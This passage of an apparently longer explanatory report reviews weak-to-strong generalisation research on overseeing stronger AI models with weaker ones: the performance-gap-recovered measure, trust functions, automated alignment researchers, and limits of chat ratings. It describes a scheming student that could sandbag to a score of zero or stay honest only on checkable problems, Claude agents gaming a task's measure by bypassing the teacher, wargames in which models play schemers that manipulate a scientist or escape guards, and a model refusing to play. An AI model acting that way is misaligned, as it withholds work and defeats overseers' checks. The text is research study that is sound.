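If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 72%, and a copy of the student trained on correct answers scores 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

A student model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a great deal before it sees the teacher's labels. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether a program does what the user asked. The teacher's labels only have to show which question the student should answer, and even labels with many mistakes may do that. However, the student may also learn to copy the mistakes.

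On 22 sets of language questions, the strongest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In the hardest case, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, simple training recovered about 25%. That figure rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers differed from the teacher's.

Results were worse on chess puzzles, where a given teacher recovered a smaller share of the gap as the student got stronger, and the smallest teachers recovered almost nothing. They were worst for predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, where PGR was usually about 10%. This task is the most like the engineer's, because it requires judging quality and has no answer key. So in these early experiments, a larger gap could help or hurt, depending on the task.

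### Newer results

The labels usually come from easier or more familiar cases than the ones the overseer needs help with. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that when the data changed in this way, simple training often left the strong model worse than its weak teachers. Their method, which learns how much weight to give each of several teachers, did over 30% better than the alternatives on unfamiliar data.

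Choosing the most accurate teacher can be a mistake, at least for linear learners, a simple class of models, as Li and Cai (2026) proved in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. A student drops errors that it has no way to represent and inherits the rest. In one of their examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in both of two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. They also proved that no amount of unlabelled data can always show which teacher is better for a given student. The overseer needs some correct answers from elsewhere, though perhaps not many.

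A *trust function* instead uses correct answers to predict which of the teacher's labels are right. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate the probability that an answer was correct, based on the teacher's internal state at the end of that answer. They trained the network on questions with known answers, then used it to score the teacher's answers to new questions. They trained the student only on the highest-scoring answers.

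| Task (student) | Teacher | Student before training | Trained on randomly chosen weak labels | Trained on trusted weak labels | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (Qwen3-14B) | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics (Qwen3-8B) | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles (Qwen3-14B) | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

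These students did about as well as if people had given them correct answers, and in chess they did better. The result is impressive for teachers this weak, but it is partly due to what the students could already do. On general knowledge, the student scored 79.4% before training on any labels, so it would already have had a PGR of about 0.78. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure recovery from the untrained student's score rather than the teacher's. By their measure, randomly chosen labels recovered 87% of the possible improvement on general knowledge, and trusted labels recovered all of it.

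The chess students trained on trusted labels probably beat those trained on correct answers because of which puzzles the trust function kept. It tended to keep easier puzzles, which seems to have helped the smaller students but doesn't explain the larger students' gains. The method worked less well with another model family, OLMo. A 13-billion-parameter OLMo student reached 41.5% on chess with trusted labels, compared with 54.5% with correct answers.

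Chains of intermediate models also helped, as Burns and colleagues had found earlier in chess. When each student became the teacher of the next larger one, the final Qwen3-14B model solved 48.2% of the chess puzzles, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest teacher. But the experimenters had enough solved puzzles to train trust functions along the way, which an overseer with no correct answers couldn't do. She also couldn't train a trust function on multiple-choice questions and rely on it for a different kind of task, since its accuracy fell when the task format changed.

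A trust function might be useful to the engineer even if she never trains a student. Xu and colleagues found that a model's confidence poorly predicted its mistakes, and here too the trust function usually identified correct answers better than the teacher's confidence did. If something similar works on an assistant's comments about a report, she could use it to decide which comments are worth her time. Reading a weak model's internal state should also be safer than reading a strong model's, because the strong model might have learned to hide something there.

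The highest score for a hard judgement task comes from research by AI systems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for better ways to train a small Qwen student with an even smaller Qwen teacher. The task was again to predict which chat replies people prefer. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

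The methods did not always work on other tasks and models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plainer account of the same study, reports PGRs of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding for the best method. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. The researchers tried only one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, and the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they didn't draw out the model's own judgement well enough. So far, they have achieved the near-perfect score only with a pair of very small models.

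### A student that resists

The students in these experiments had no reason to do badly. A scheming student would have a reason, and the labels may not be enough to stop it. Suppose that the engineer's trusted model labels a thousand short arguments as sound or flawed, and a strong model learns to match the labels. The strong model may have learned to identify sound arguments, to predict the weak model's labels, or to answer honestly about arguments the weak model could assess and as it likes about the rest. All three fit the labels about equally well, and they differ mainly on the long derivations that the engineer can't follow.

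Training can force a model to improve, as the sandbagging experiments showed, but only up to the level of the examples it learns from. With a weak teacher, that level is the teacher's own. Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures only the student's improvement beyond that level, which a resisting student could withhold. That student could score a PGR of 0 and look like a model that had failed to generalise.

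Jang and colleagues came closer to testing this with models trained to underperform. The models recovered their ability from example solutions, but a weak teacher's solutions would often be wrong and could not show the student how to do anything the teacher can't.

The overseer could instead train the strong model on hard problems whose answers people can check, and hope that its good behaviour carries over to problems they can't check. For example, cryptography might serve as practice for AI safety research. This avoids weak labels, and a cooperative model may well generalise in the right way. But a schemer that can tell cryptography from safety research could be honest about one and not the other, so good results on the checkable problems would be little evidence of how it behaves on the rest.

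The Anthropic study includes a small example of capable models exploiting a measure. On the mathematics task, one Claude agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On the coding task, another agent ran the programs to see which ones worked. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the results. The agents were pursuing a high score, and nothing suggests that they had hidden aims, but people still had to inspect their methods to learn whether the weak teacher had contributed anything.

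The targets in Engels and colleagues' games tried to win. In that respect the games, although they involve no training, are better evidence about resistance than the training experiments.

### Role-play, short games and chat ratings

The targets tried to win because Engels and colleagues instructed them to. A model that plays a schemer for one game may be less skilled or persistent at scheming than one that has pursued a hidden aim through months of training. The researchers would have preferred to train models to be adversarial, but they could not do this with many of the commercial ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play the wargame so often that they left it out.

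The wargame also depends heavily on the model that narrates it. In 12% of the transcripts, the AI was trying to manipulate a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma, who shares her name with a character on a chatbot website. The narrator invents these people and also decides who has won, so a guard's rating may partly measure how well it writes plans that the narrator will judge successful. An AI that can describe a clever escape in a story also might not be able to carry it out.

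The games are short, with five turns in the wargame and three rounds in the debate, so no target can spend weeks gaining an overseer's confidence before misleading her. The flaws in the code game were also simpler than real ones and often obvious to people. In these respects, the guards had an easier job than the engineer's assistant would. But they worked without an engineer, and a person who knows the grid might catch some of what a weak guard misses. The experimenters measured only single checks and calculated how a chain of them would perform.

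Chat ratings are an awkward measure of general ability because they record which reply people liked. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) cites Wu and Aji's finding that a single Elo score gives too much weight to fluent style and too little to factual accuracy. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines unequal access to Chatbot Arena's data and an undisclosed policy that let developers test several versions of a model privately and withdraw results selectively. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two further biases in a new set of votes, which favoured the reply on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now corrects for both.

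These problems affect the general scale, and so the slopes and everything calculated from them, but not the win rates that Engels and colleagues observed between actual pairs of models. If chat votes stop reflecting improvements among very capable models, two models with similar ratings could differ greatly in what they can hide. There is already some sign of this. Arena rates Claude Fable 5 at 1506 and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out months earlier, at 1505. Under the Elo formula, people would prefer the newer model's reply almost exactly half the time. An overseer who relied on these ratings would conclude that the two models had no capability gap and that either could check the other on equal terms.
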